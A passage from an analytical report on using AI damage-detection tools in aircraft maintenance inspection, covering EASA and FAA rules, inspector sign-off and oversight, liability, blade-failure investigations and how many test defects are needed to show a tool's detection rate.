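The inspector must then decide whether the structure is free of defects, has only allowable damage, or needs a deeper inspection or repair before the aircraft flies again. The software supports this choice, so EASA classes it as Level 1B. The inspector still makes the final decision and signs for it.

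European rules already let a maintenance organisation replace the test equipment a manufacturer specifies with an alternative it has verified as equivalent. EASA reads this as allowing equipment with AI, provided the organisation demonstrates to its authority that the equipment detects damage as well as the specified equipment does. EASA also compares the software to a human inspector, who is qualified only for certain methods on certain structures, so software trained on bonded metal should not inspect carbon fibre.

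EASA expects the tool to make inspections more consistent, especially at night, when people's attention varies. It also warns that inspectors may check less thoroughly if they are very confident in the system and it reports no defect. Experiments described earlier support that concern. The consequences could be serious, because many inspections exist to catch damage before it grows to a critical size.

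EASA's answer to this risk is rather weak. It reasons that as long as a person makes the final decision, over-reliance is one more human factors problem, and that organisations already have safety management systems for those. But safety management depends heavily on people reporting errors and hazards, and nobody can report a crack that both the software and the inspector missed. The crack may go unnoticed for years, or until the part fails.

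The level also describes how the designers meant the tool to be used, and inspectors may use it differently. In the earlier example of 1,000 blades, the tool leaves about 940 unmarked. The tool is an assistant if the inspector checks those too. If the inspector checks only the marked blades, the software has in effect accepted the rest by itself, which is closer to Level 2 or 3, even though the screen, the manual and the signature are the same.

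### Why the signature rule limits automation

Under EU rules, a person signs off each maintenance task when it is finished, and another signature then releases the aircraft. EASA expects that Level 1 tools will not require changes to these rules, because a person still signs off every task.

The arrangement is harder to maintain at Level 2, because a person has to both oversee what the system does and sign for it. EASA thinks the current rules may allow this but may limit what the system can do. Suppose a Level 2 tool accepts 900 clean blades and passes the other 100 to the inspector, who has to sign for all 1,000. Examining the 900 would remove most of the time saving, but without that check the signature would cover 900 blades that no person has judged. ST Engineering's engine workshop has a small version of this problem with its sorting system, since the company keeps final acceptance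 with qualified people.

A defender of Level 2 could reply that people already sign for things they have not seen. The person who releases an aircraft relies on colleagues' signatures for individual tasks, and an inspector using an eddy-current probe relies on its reading. This is a good objection, but those colleagues are trained, authorised and answerable for their work, and the probe is a calibrated instrument with a known response. The argument therefore depends on whether the organisation has good grounds for relying on the AI tool in the same way.

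EASA (2026) proposed a test in a paper for a September conference of aviation authorities in Kuala Lumpur. If people fully and independently verify a tool's output, the tool may not need formal qualification. If an organisation relies on the output in safety-related work without that verification, the tool should be qualified to a level that matches the risk. An inspector who examines only 59 marked blades has not verified the result for the other 941. On this test, the inspector's signature is not enough for those blades, and the organisation has to either have them checked or obtain proper evidence for the tool.

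Level 3 directly contradicts the present rules. Today an aircraft stays on the ground after maintenance until a person declares the work properly done. EASA says Level 3 would replace this with a system that withdraws an aircraft from service when it finds that the aircraft is not airworthy. If a camera fails today, the inspection is incomplete and nobody can sign for it. Under Level 3, the system would detect no defect through a failed camera, and the aircraft would keep flying unless somebody had designed against this.

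Changing the rules would also be slow. EASA notes that about a dozen countries certify the designs of large aeroplanes, but more than a hundred register aircraft and oversee their maintenance. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the pilot school FTE Jerez, says in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that EASA does not expect to approve Level 2 or 3A systems before 2035, or Level 3B before 2050. AI is improving much faster than the pace of these approvals, so the legal obstacles to its use in inspection may well last longer than the technical ones.

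The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, told Halldale that people must remain the only decision-makers and that AI used in maintenance should be certified to the same standards as other aviation systems. Money.ro's *Putem avea încredere în zborurile de pasageri asistate de inteligența artificială?* reports that aviation professionals surveyed by EASA in 2024 and 2025 accepted AI for analysis and assistance but wanted clear rules on responsibility and human intervention. CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper* adds that 66.7 per cent of respondents to an EASA ethics survey rejected at least one AI scenario. Because they judged several scenarios, little can be concluded from that figure about their views on inspection tools.

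### The American position

The FAA appears to have no policy on AI that inspects aircraft, so its position has to be inferred from documents about drones, video and the physical presence of supervisors.

Drones have come furthest in gaining regulatory acceptance. In 2024 the FAA accepted a plan by Delta Air Lines to inspect aircraft with camera drones, at first after lightning strikes. Delta says it was the first American airline to obtain this acceptance and has added the method to the maintenance manual for its whole mainline fleet. According to AviTrader (2024), the drones fly around the aircraft without a pilot's input, but trained technicians and inspectors evaluate the images before the aircraft returns to service, much as in a traditional inspection. The FAA thus accepted a new way of taking pictures but left people to judge them. Other authorities have also accepted drones. Aviation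 Week reports that Jet Aviation in Switzerland is allowed to use them for general visual inspections as well as after lightning strikes, and that Airbus and Boeing have both accepted drones from Donecle and its competitor Mainblades.

The FAA has guidance on when remote inspections and tests are suitable for its own work and that of its designees, the people it appoints to act for it. *Use of Remote Technology* (2020) lists factors such as how complex, new and safety-critical the item is, how well the staff understand the equipment, and whether the video resolution is good enough. *N 8900.689* refers to a formal process for deciding, function by function, whether the agency's inspectors may work remotely. These documents do not govern an airline's borescope inspections, but an airline could sensibly apply the same criteria to images it sends to a specialist or software elsewhere.

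The FAA has been less consistent about people who supervise from a distance. According to a 2020 FAA memo quoted in Aircraft Maintenance Technology, the agency's regulations do not prohibit the industry from using video. But one rule requires a mechanic who supervises someone else's maintenance work to be available "in person", and on 3 September 2024 the FAA's lawyers concluded that it "does not allow for remote supervision of maintenance", according to the pilots' association AOPA. AOPA's columnist, reporting the views of fellow mechanics, found this unreasonable because a call or text message is often enough. Industry groups also objected, and Aviation Week's *Drone Inspections Illustrate Faults Of “Moss Interpretation”* used drones to argue against the lawyers' conclusion.

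The FAA suspended the interpretation the following month. According to its letter, quoted in AEA's *FAA Suspends Part 43 Legal Interpretation on Aircraft Maintenance*, the suspension does not settle the matter and will last until the agency issues new guidance. The dispute concerns supervision of workers, so it probably would not stop a qualified inspector at the engine from using AI. But it could matter a great deal to a company that wants an uncertificated worker to hold the probe while a specialist in another city reviews the software's findings.

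### Can an AI be the independent inspector?

After a critical task, a second person often checks the work. Present rules do not let a tool take that person's place, even one that seems well suited to the check, such as software that compares fitted bolts with a parts list. The British guidance described earlier calls for a qualified person who did not do the task and who attests to the result. American rules require an authorised person for every item on the airline's required inspection list. Software meets neither requirement, because it is not a person and cannot hold an authorisation. FAA's *N 8900.632* (2022) directed the agency's inspectors to evaluate each operator's procedures for these lists.

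The European rule is slightly more flexible because its "error-capturing method" can also be a functional test. An organisation could argue that an automatic check of every bolt head against the parts list should count because it is closer to a functional test than to an inspection. The guidance does not address this argument, and an authority would probably want strong evidence before accepting it.

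There are good arguments for letting software do the second inspection. It did not do the work, does not get tired and is not swayed by a manager's seniority. British rules let one person reinspect their own work in unforeseen circumstances when nobody else is available, and an automatic check might well be better than that. Nobody else inspected the work of the manager who fitted the wrong bolts to the aircraft of flight 5390. The manager was tired and convinced that the bolts were right, and would probably have passed them again. A camera that measured the bolt heads could have shown that they were too small.

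The arguments against it are mostly practical. An inspector of flight controls moves the system through its full range and checks that everything is locked, which cannot be done from a photograph. The check may also be less independent than it looks. If the technician who did the work also takes the pictures, that technician decides what the software examines and could retake a picture from different angles until the warning disappears. If the technician and the software use the same incorrect parts list, the technician will fit the wrong bolt and the software will accept it.

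A similar problem arises if two people inspect but both use the tool. Suppose, as before, that an unaided inspector misses 25 defects in 100, the tool misses 5, and an inspector who looks only at the tool's marks dismisses one true mark in ten. If these errors are otherwise independent and a finding by either person counts, the pairs compare as follows.

| First and second inspector | Defects missed out of 100 |
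|---|---|
| Neither uses the tool | 6.3 |
| Both look only at the tool's marks | 6.0 |
| One looks only at the marks, the other inspects without the tool | 3.6 |

Two inspectors who both use the tool do hardly better than two without it, because the tool never showed either of them 5 of the 6 defects they miss. A pair in which only one inspector uses the tool misses far fewer. The figures are invented, and in practice some defects are hard for everybody, but keeping one inspector away from the tool should still help in most cases. An organisation that adopts AI for critical tasks should therefore have the second person inspect without it and use the software as an additional check.

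### When a signature amounts to oversight

Human oversight is a standard answer to worries about AI, but a signature on a maintenance inspection is not enough to show that it took place. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight as a deliberate activity in which people monitor an AI system and intervene when necessary, and measures its effectiveness by how far it makes harm less likely or less severe. A signature records that somebody accepted a result, but not whether they monitored the system or could have intervened.

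EASA likewise says in its conference paper that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, human involvement does not take a system out of the high-risk category under draft EU guidelines on the AI Act.

Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do so. In their general account, overseers can notice a problem only if they have the relevant information, detect it and interpret it correctly. To act on the problem, they need the authority, skill and willingness to intervene, and the intervention must be feasible in the circumstances. For an inspector who signs for an AI-supported inspection, these requirements translate into five conditions.

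The inspector needs enough time, and an organisation can calculate whether the work card allows it. If the card allows 45 minutes for 1,000 blades, the inspector has 2.7 seconds per blade, while people in the blade tests took about 21 seconds per borescope picture. At that speed, the inspector could examine the 59 marked blades and about 70 others in 45 minutes, and the signature would also cover some 870 blades that nobody had looked at properly. Gaube and colleagues note that productivity targets can reward people for accepting AI output quickly, and a work card like this does so even if nobody tells the inspector to hurry.

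The inspector also needs access to the part, or at least to the raw images. An inspector who sees only the pictures the software selected cannot find what it overlooked. Raw video is better but still limits the inspector to what the probe filmed. If a specialist reviews the video after the technician has closed the engine, another look means reopening it, so the specialist is much less likely to ask for one. The specialist should review the video while the probe is still in the engine.

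Inspectors need to be able to judge a nick or a crack without help, an ability they may lose if the tool does most of the searching. Gaube and colleagues say that overseers also increasingly need to understand how models behave and fail, which few aircraft inspectors have learned. Inspectors do not have to know how a neural network works, but they should know, for example, that a high score on a familiar-looking mark may mean little if the picture is unlike those the model was trained on.

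An inspector's authority matters most when the software finds nothing but the inspector has doubts. Removing a blade that the software passed costs money and may cause the aircraft to miss its departure slot, and a manager can now cite the software's result to argue against removal. American rules already limit who may overrule an inspector, and airlines should make clear that the software's result does not entitle anyone else to do so. Airlines should also not hold disagreements with the software against inspectors, whether they rejected a part it passed or accepted one it flagged, because formal authority means little if inspectors regularly have to justify using it.

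Finally, the inspector has to know the tool's limits for the part at hand. An inspector starting on a blade with a new coating, for example, should see on the screen or the work card whether the tool has been shown to work on that coating and which types of damage it does not recognise. Listing the approved operating range in a manual is not enough. This information also needs to be updated along with the software.

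Even if all five conditions hold, an inspector sees one engine at a time and cannot tell that a tool has begun to miss more cracks across the fleet. Gaube and colleagues therefore describe further layers of oversight, in which developers monitor the system's performance over many cases and compliance staff enforce the rules. In a maintenance organisation, an engineer could compare the tool's findings with later workshop results, and compliance staff could check whether inspectors have the time the procedure requires. Either the engineer or the compliance staff should be able to suspend the tool.

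Adding overseers does not always improve oversight, because each may leave a problem to the others. Gaube and colleagues identified this risk with two designated overseers when they tried their template for planning oversight on a hiring system. An inspector and an engineer who share a tool could do the same unless the procedure gives each a separate task. The researchers also tried the template on air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis, but not on aircraft maintenance. The trials suggest that the template helps people spot gaps in a plan, but they did not measure whether the resulting oversight catches more errors.

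### Who is blamed for the tool's error

Suppose a tool labels a crack as a scratch within limits, the inspector accepts the label and signs, and the blade later breaks. The inspector's name is on the record. The maintenance organisation authorised the inspector and chose the tool, and the airline is responsible for the aircraft's airworthiness. The company that made the tool does not appear in the release. Whether it has to pay damages depends on its contract and on national liability law, not on the maintenance rules.

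Holding the inspector responsible gives one identifiable person a strong reason to look carefully. Some inspectors would check less if they could escape blame by pointing to the tool. It also prevents an organisation from blaming every error on the computer. EASA's concept paper defines accountability partly as being able to explain one's aims and reasons, and unlike a detection model, an inspector can do this.

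The drawback is that blame may fall on someone who had no realistic chance of preventing the error. In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, Ståhl and Romani (2026) describe an imaginary forklift whose AI fails to recognise a person and does not brake. The driver gets no warning, and no record shows whether the sensors or the training data were at fault. They argue that responsibility for new risks should rest with those who design, make and deploy the technology. A licensed aircraft inspector has more training and authority than a forklift driver, but an inspector with 2.7 seconds per blade is not in a much better position. Blaming that inspector also leaves the faulty software in use in every other hangar that has it.

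A fair division would follow who could have prevented the error. No rule lays down the following, but it fits the five conditions.

| What went wrong | Who could best have prevented it |
|---|---|
| The tool marked the crack, and an inspector with enough time dismissed it without looking | The inspector |
| The tool missed a visible crack, and the work card covered only marked blades | The maintenance organisation |
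| The organisation used the tool on a blade type outside its approved range | Whoever approved that use |
| An update made the tool worse, and the supplier did not disclose it | The supplier, and the organisation if it skipped its own check |

Software also makes it less clear what an organisation knows. A release certifies that there are no known problems that endanger the flight. In the earlier example, a threshold of 0.50 hid the box around a real dent. If the software stored that box in a file that nobody opened, the inspector did not know about the dent, but a lawyer for the passengers might argue that the organisation did. The maintenance rules described here do not settle this. Organisations could delete the low scores, but engineers need that data to find out why the tool failed. It would be better for authorities to state that an unreviewed score is not a known defect, and to require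 organisations to review samples of these scores.

To work out who was responsible after a failure, investigators would need the raw video, the model version, its threshold, the marks it displayed and what the inspector did with each. Part-145 requires organisations to keep detailed maintenance records for three years. In the earlier example, a crack takes 6,000 flights to grow from detectable to critical size, or about three years at 2,000 flights a year. By the time such a crack causes a failure, the video that could show whether the tool or the inspector missed it may already be gone.

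## What evidence shows that a tool is safe to use

Investigators can find out why an inspection missed a crack only if the images were kept, as they were in the case of United Airlines flight 1175. On 13 February 2018, the Boeing 777 was about 120 miles from Honolulu with 378 people on board when a fan blade in its right engine broke. Most of the engine's inlet and cowling came away, and fragments made two small holes in the fuselage. The crew landed the aircraft and nobody was hurt. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Aviation Incident Final Report* (2021), the blade broke at a fatigue crack. The engine's maker, Pratt & Whitney, had inspected the blade in 2010 and 2015, and both times the images showed a mark where the crack began.

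### The mark that inspectors put down to paint

The blades of this engine are hollow, and the crack started on the inside wall, where an inspector cannot see it. Pratt & Whitney developed a method called thermal acoustic imaging in about 2005 to find such cracks. Sound energy shakes the blade, the two faces of a crack rub together and produce heat, and a thermal sensor detects the heat at the surface. A computer processes the images and can enhance them, and an inspector judges them on a monitor. This method differs from the AI tools described so far, but the inspector likewise has to decide whether a mark on a screen is damage.

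The mark on the blade was small in 2010 and larger by 2015. Each time, the inspector attributed it to a flaw in the paint used in the process, and the blade went back into service. The 2015 record contains the note "paint". The engine made another 1,464 flights before the blade broke.

The inspector in 2015 had worked for the company for more than 34 years and was a lead inspector for non-destructive testing, but had only about 40 hours of on-the-job training in this method, from a colleague on the other shift. Certification in eddy-current or ultrasonic inspection takes 40 hours in a classroom and then 1,200 or 1,600 hours of practice. Industry practice did not require a formal training programme for a "new and emerging technology", and Pratt & Whitney classed the method as one. It still did so in 2018, after inspecting more than 9,000 blades. When the company did offer a course, it did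 not let either inspector attend, because they had a backlog of blades to clear.

The procedure required inspectors to send any blade they could not clearly evaluate to an engineer, who might order an ultrasonic or X-ray test. But the engineers never told inspectors whether the blades they had rejected were really cracked. Afternoon sun through the room's large windows produced ghost images, and so did workers who came in to cool off in summer. The NTSB named the lack of a training and certification programme as the probable cause of the blade failure and the lack of feedback as a contributing factor.

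Afterwards Pratt & Whitney reviewed the inspection records of all 9,606 blades it had examined this way, and in 2019 the FAA required the inspection at regular intervals. The NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* describes how another blade broke in the same engine model on 20 February 2021, about five minutes after United flight 328 left Denver. Software had found two "low-level indications" in that blade at an overhaul in 2016, according to Fortune's *Jet engine that broke apart on United flight not adequately inspected* (2023), and an inspector had attributed them to camera noise or loose grit. The NTSB thought the company should have repainted and reinspected the blade, or sent the images to a team for review, but apparently neither happened. The review of 9,606 blades presumably included this one, so a second look at an ambiguous image seems a weak safeguard.

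In both cases the equipment recorded something at the overhaul, and the inspector explained it away. A test of the scanner on cracked blades might well have gone perfectly without revealing this problem. Authorities therefore have to approve an inspection method together with the people who use it and the procedures they follow. For an AI tool, the evidence should cover how the organisation trains inspectors to read its marks, how long they have for each picture, what they must do with a doubtful mark and how they learn whether they were right. Long use cannot replace this evidence. More than 9,000 inspections at Pratt & Whitney did not expose the problem, because a cracked blade that had passed looked like any other until it broke.

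### Is an AI tool like a calibrated instrument?

In its 2024 concept paper, EASA compares an AI tool with test equipment. European rules require maintenance organisations to calibrate their tools to an officially recognised standard. For non-destructive testing, the aircraft manufacturer defines one or more test pieces with an artificial defect of a certain type and size, and the organisation adjusts the instrument to match. EASA applies the "very same philosophy" to machine learning. The manufacturer would define a data set, and the maintenance organisation would train the model on it and then demonstrate that the model classifies all the standard samples correctly. The organisation could then ask its authority to accept the tool under the rule on verified equivalents described earlier.

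The manufacturer is the right party to define a physical standard because it knows which damage is dangerous, and the organisation can work within existing rules. The standard would also make a good routine check. An inspector who films a reference blade at the start of each shift would notice a dirty lens, a failing lamp or an unannounced software change.

Calibration works because an instrument's response depends physically on the defect. A deeper notch disturbs an eddy current more, so a technician who has checked a probe on notches of 0.5 and 1.0 millimetres has good reason to trust it at 0.8. We have no similar reason to trust a neural network between the cases it was tested on. It may find nicks of 0.5 and 1.0 millimetres on clean metal and miss one of 0.8 next to a streak of soot. The detectors that Wang and colleagues tested, for example, did much worse when only the lighting changed.

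EASA's outline also seems to use the same data set for training and the demonstration. A network with a million adjustable numbers can memorise a few hundred pictures, so a perfect score on them shows only that the training worked. EASA probably meant this as a loose analogy, not a plan to skip separate testing, since its general process for developing AI includes independent checks of the data and the model. Still, a maintenance organisation that read only the damage-detection example could conclude that passing the standard samples is enough.

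It is also hard to demonstrate that a tool is equivalent to the present method, because for many visual inspections nobody has measured how well the present method detects damage. The inspectors who examined the retired 737 differed so much from one another that a tool could perform as well as one of them and still miss most small cracks.

### How many defects a test needs

Suppose that a tool finds every defect in a test. If its real detection rate is p, the chance of finding all n defects is pⁿ. At a rate of 90 per cent, a tool would find 28 out of 28 with a probability of 0.9²⁸, or about 0.052, and 29 out of 29 with a probability of about 0.047. Engineers usually ask for 95 per cent confidence, which means that a tool below the required rate should have less than a 5 per cent chance of passing. Finding 29 defects out of 29 is therefore the smallest result that supports a claim of at least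 90 per cent detection. In general, a test without a miss needs

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(p)

defects. The number rises steeply with the rate that the organisation wants to demonstrate, and rises again if the test allows a miss.

| Detection rate to demonstrate | Defects needed, no misses | Defects needed, one miss |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |

A good tool can also fail a small test. One that detects 95 per cent of defects has only a 23 per cent chance of finding all 29, and one that detects 99 per cent has a 75 per cent chance. A weaker tool can pass if it gets enough attempts. If a supplier submits ten versions that each detect 90 per cent of defects, and their results are independent, there is a 38 per cent chance that at least one will find all 29. An organisation should therefore ask how many earlier tests were run before it relies on a perfect score.

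The figure applies only to defects like those in the test. If 5 of the 29 are cracks and the rest are nicks and dents, finding all 5 cracks supports a detection rate of only about 55 per cent for cracks. The defects also have to be separate. Twenty-nine pictures of one crack are little better evidence than one picture, since a tool that recognises the crack in one will probably recognise it in the others.

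Collecting enough real defects for such a test takes a long time because they are rare. If one blade in 1,000 is damaged, an organisation has to inspect about 29,000 blades to collect 29 defects and about 300,000 to collect 299. At 80 blades per engine inspection, that takes roughly 360 and 3,700 inspections respectively. The organisation would also have to establish the true condition of every blade with a better method. Otherwise the test leaves out the defects that everybody missed and overstates the tool's performance.

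A tool's miss rate can be tested on the scrapped blades that workshops keep, but somebody has already found the damage on those blades, so the hardest cases are missing. Technicians can also cut nicks of any size into sound blades, but a cut notch may look much cleaner than a fatigue crack. Pooling images from many airlines would probably help most, if competitors agreed to share pictures of their own damaged engines. False alarms are far easier to measure because sound blades are plentiful. A test on 1,000 of them will measure a false alarm rate of 5 per cent to within about 1.4 percentage points. A supplier may therefore know its tool's false alarm rate quite precisely and its miss rate only roughly, although the miss rate matters more for safety.

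EASA's damage-detection example sets no number of samples. A sensible number would depend on what the tool replaces. If an inspector still searches every blade and uses the tool as a second reader, a 90 per cent detection rate may be ample. If nobody looks at the unmarked blades, the organisation needs to test the tool on a number of defects much closer to 299 than to 29.

### Operating range and data in the MLEAP project

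Evidence that a tool detects damage is useful only if its scope is clear, so assurance starts with writing down the tool's approved operating range. For a borescope tool, this would name the engine types and blade stages, the coatings, the types of damage and the smallest size of each, the probes, and the limits on distance, brightness and dirt. In its paper for the September 2026 conference, EASA suggests that authorities also ask what a system should not be used for.

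A written range serves some of the same purposes as detailed requirements do for ordinary software. Werner (2026) explains in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* that aviation software standards such as DO-178 are insufficient for AI because they assume that developers build a program from requirements. A model gets its behaviour from data, so the next step is to show that the data represent the range.

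EASA's two-year MLEAP research project examined how companies could show that a machine-learning tool is safe to use. The contractors were Airbus Protect, the French national testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis. One of the three systems they studied came from an internal Airbus project to detect dents and lightning-strike marks on aircraft in service. The MLEAP Consortium's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024) defines the system's range as all pictures of airframe structures "in acceptable lighting and blur conditions", indoors or outdoors. Nobody had recorded which pictures were taken indoors, so the team could not check directly whether the data covered both.

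The training data included 440 lightning-strike marks, but in only 28 images. Marks in one image share the same aircraft, light and weather, so the model saw lightning-strike marks in at most 28 different sets of conditions. There were more data on dents, with 3,659 images containing 1,225 dents. The labels separated dents visible in ordinary light from those visible only under an LED lamp.

The target was more than 95 per cent accuracy and recall. The consortium concluded that the project had too little data for such a large model. The model could find and classify damage but could not grade its severity. Grading severity was one of the system's most important aims because it helps determine whether the damage can be repaired. A newer model, which traces the outline of each damaged area, came closest to the target, with an accuracy of about 95 per cent. This is a good result for a research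 project, but it would not be enough to approve a tool.

An average score of 95 per cent shows little about where the errors lie. Suppose a test contains 100 dents, 10 of which are visible only under the lamp. If the model misses 5 dents, all of them in that group, it finds every easy dent but only half of the difficult ones. The *MLEAP* executive summary, by Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues, notes that developers often neglect how the remaining 5 per cent is distributed. The full report recommends explaining these errors to experts, who then decide whether they are acceptable, and warns that even a 1 per cent error rate may be too high in critical uses.

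The consortium tested many methods for showing that data are complete and representative. Several were useful, but none could measure these properties directly, and all needed careful interpretation by experts. Generalisation bounds are mathematical guarantees about how much worse a model can do on new data than on the data used to develop it. They gave precise results for networks of moderate size, but Galibert and colleagues call the bounds for deep networks inconclusive. Damage detectors are deep networks, so for now the evidence has to come mainly from testing.

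The consortium also advises that the amount of data should exceed the number of adjustable values in the model. This seems too strict, since many networks that work well have far more adjustable values than training examples. Counting combinations of conditions is probably a better guide. A tool for three types of blade, four types of damage, clean and dirty surfaces and three levels of light has to handle 72 combinations. Testing each one on 29 defects would take 2,088 defects. No organisation will collect that many soon, so organisations should test the most dangerous combinations first and leave the untested ones out of the approved range.

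### Test set, hangar trial and monitoring

The test set must be independent of the training data. Developers should split the pictures by engine or aircraft, not by individual picture, so that no blade appears in both sets. Someone other than the developer should hold the test pictures, and the labels should come from a better method than the one being tested, such as a workshop examination of the removed blade. The test set should also include dark, blurred and out-of-range pictures, to check that the tool flags them as unsuitable for assessment.

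The next step is a trial alongside ordinary inspection. Inspectors work as usual while the tool analyses the same pictures, and nobody sees its output until the inspector has recorded a result. This exposes the tool to real dirt and probe handling at no risk to the aircraft. It also lets the organisation estimate the total number of defects. Suppose the inspectors find 75, the tool finds 95, and 71 are on both lists. The tool has found about 95 per cent of the defects the inspectors found. If its misses are unrelated to theirs, it has found about 95 per cent of all defects, so there are about 100 in total.

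The estimate fails if some defects are hidden from both the inspectors and the tool. Suppose that 20 of the 100 are hidden in shadow. Of the other 80, the inspectors find 60, the tool finds 76, and 57 are on both lists. The tool again seems to find 95 per cent, and the same calculation gives a total of 80. The tool actually found 76 per cent, and the two lists contain no evidence of the other 20 defects. Some of the engines therefore have to go to a workshop after filming, where people can examine the blades with another method. Engines already due for overhaul would be the cheapest choice.

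After that, the trial should continue with inspectors who see the tool's output and work within the time allowed on the real work card. The organisation will rely on the inspector and the tool together, and the circuit-board experiment showed that people using a good tool can do worse than the tool alone.

Even a tool that passes has to be monitored, because engines, probes and cleaning methods change. EASA's list of things to watch for includes falling performance, drift in the data, misuse and cyber threats. Missed defects are the most important sign of trouble but also the slowest to appear. If workshop checks confirm 20 defects a year on blades that the tool has examined, a tool with a miss rate of 5 per cent will miss one of them on average, or three if the rate triples. But the unchanged tool would also miss three or more in about one year out of 13 by chance. The organisation should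 therefore also track measures that can change within days, such as the number of marks per 1,000 blades, the share that inspectors reject and the brightness of the pictures. A sudden change in any of these is a good reason to check the tool, although it does not prove that the tool is missing more damage.

The workshop should also report its findings to the inspector who judged the picture. Pratt & Whitney's inspectors never got this information, and sending it costs almost nothing.

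### Updates learned from users

Suppliers improve their models with inspectors' corrections, so the tool in the hangar may soon differ from the one that passed the test. It is safest to freeze the version in use, collect corrections separately and release a new version only after it has passed its own test. This rules out models that keep adjusting themselves during use.

The overall score is not enough to compare two versions of a tool. Suppose the old version finds 95 of 100 test defects and the new one finds 96. The new version may have found all 5 that the old one missed, but missed 4 that the old one found. If those 4 are all cracks at the blade root, the update is bad despite the higher score. Testers should run both versions on the same pictures and examine every defect that only the old version found.

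Each update also makes the test set less reliable. Developers who see which defects their model missed will try to fix those errors, and after several rounds the model performs better on the test set than on new engines. Corrections used for training can also contaminate the test set if they include pictures of an engine in it, so the supplier needs to track engine and blade serial numbers. Replacing the test defects is slow because they are rare. This is a good argument for a few well-tested updates a year instead of frequent small ones, even though inspectors will have to work with the model's known faults for longer.

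### The same miss in every hangar

A model with a high overall detection rate can still miss the same crack on every aircraft it inspects. Suppose that ten aircraft of one type have the same crack in an awkward place, where an unaided inspector has a 30 per cent chance of finding it. If ten inspectors each check one aircraft independently, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3 per cent. One report may be enough to protect the whole fleet, because the manufacturer or the authority can then order everyone to check that place. But if all ten organisations rely on one model that does not recognise this crack, nobody will find it, even if the model detects 95 per cent of cracks overall.

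Repeated inspections lose value for the same reason. If the model misses 5 per cent of cracks and would miss the same ones every time, 5 per cent remain after three inspections. In the earlier example of inspectors who each miss 30 per cent independently, 2.7 per cent remain. A tool with a sixth of the inspectors' miss rate could therefore leave nearly twice as many cracks on the aircraft. This is the worst case for the tool. The model may later find cracks it missed at first, because cracks grow and the probe's angle and the light differ between inspections. Inspectors do not miss cracks independently either. In the earlier example with awkward places, 15 per cent remained after three human inspections, and at Pratt & Whitney two inspections five years apart ended with the same wrong explanation.

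Fixed cameras and templates give the model a consistent view of each blade, which should improve its average detection. But they also remove the chance variation that might reveal a hidden crack at the next inspection, so repeated inspections can become more likely to miss the same crack. Using a second supplier's model helps only if its training pictures have different gaps.

It would be safer to use a different method, or an inspector who does not see the tool's marks, at every second or third inspection. Manufacturers should also be slow to lengthen inspection intervals because of a tool's average detection rate. Those intervals are based on the assumption that each inspection gives a fresh chance of finding a missed crack, which is least likely to hold when the same model is used every time.

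A large advantage of a shared model is that once somebody discovers what it misses, the supplier can correct it for every hangar at once and rerun it on all the stored images, perhaps overnight. Organisations can do the rerun only if they keep the raw images, including those in which the tool found nothing.

### What European rules will require

EASA published its first proposed rules on AI, Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. They are general specifications for trustworthy AI, and Halldale points out that they do not depend on a particular technology. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) quotes EASA as wanting to allow "controlled experimentation with AI in lower-risk areas". EASA's September 2026 paper outlines AI assurance, which covers evidence that a system works safely within its declared range, robustness tests, monitoring, version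 control, and checks on how developers collect, select and label data. These are largely the steps described above. EASA expects MLEAP's findings to support the rules.

The process advanced slowly in 2026. Comments on the proposal closed in March, according to AVweb. The proposed Issue 3 of the concept paper, open for comment until 12 August, adds reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which reasons with explicit rules. Bailey reported that the second proposal, for individual areas of aviation, was due in 2026.

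This does not clearly cover inspection tools, because they are equipment that maintenance organisations use on the ground, not part of an aircraft. *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, a set of slides by Waller from November 2025, shows "trustworthy AI tools" as a strand of EASA's work from 2024 to 2027, separate from the rulemaking. Requirements for borescope software may therefore come from that strand, and would probably build on EASA's test, described earlier, of when a tool needs qualification.

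The EU's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its obligations take effect in phases. It affects aviation mainly through Article 108, which amends the EU's basic aviation law so that future aviation rules on AI safety components take account of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, such as those on data, record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy. According to EASA, the 2025 proposal responds to those requirements and is meant to support AI in the areas of aviation that Article 108 covers, and the framework could later be extended to other areas. The EASA terms of reference for the work list regulations on subjects including pilot licensing, air traffic control, aerodromes and ground handling.

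The Act will probably influence the rules for maintenance tools indirectly, through aviation law. Borescope software may not count as a safety component, since it never flies. EASA appears to have set no date for rules on maintenance tools. Ten months after publishing its general proposal, it had not finished with the comments, and the rules for individual areas still have to follow, so binding requirements before 2028 look unlikely.

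Until then, maintenance organisations have to convince their own authority, usually by arguing that the tool is a verified equivalent. EASA advises authorities to ask applicants for the tool's intended function and limits, the human role, the data sources, the validation evidence and the monitoring plan before discussing how to approve it. This is good advice, but it leaves each authority to decide how many defects are enough, so two authorities could reach opposite decisions about the same tool.
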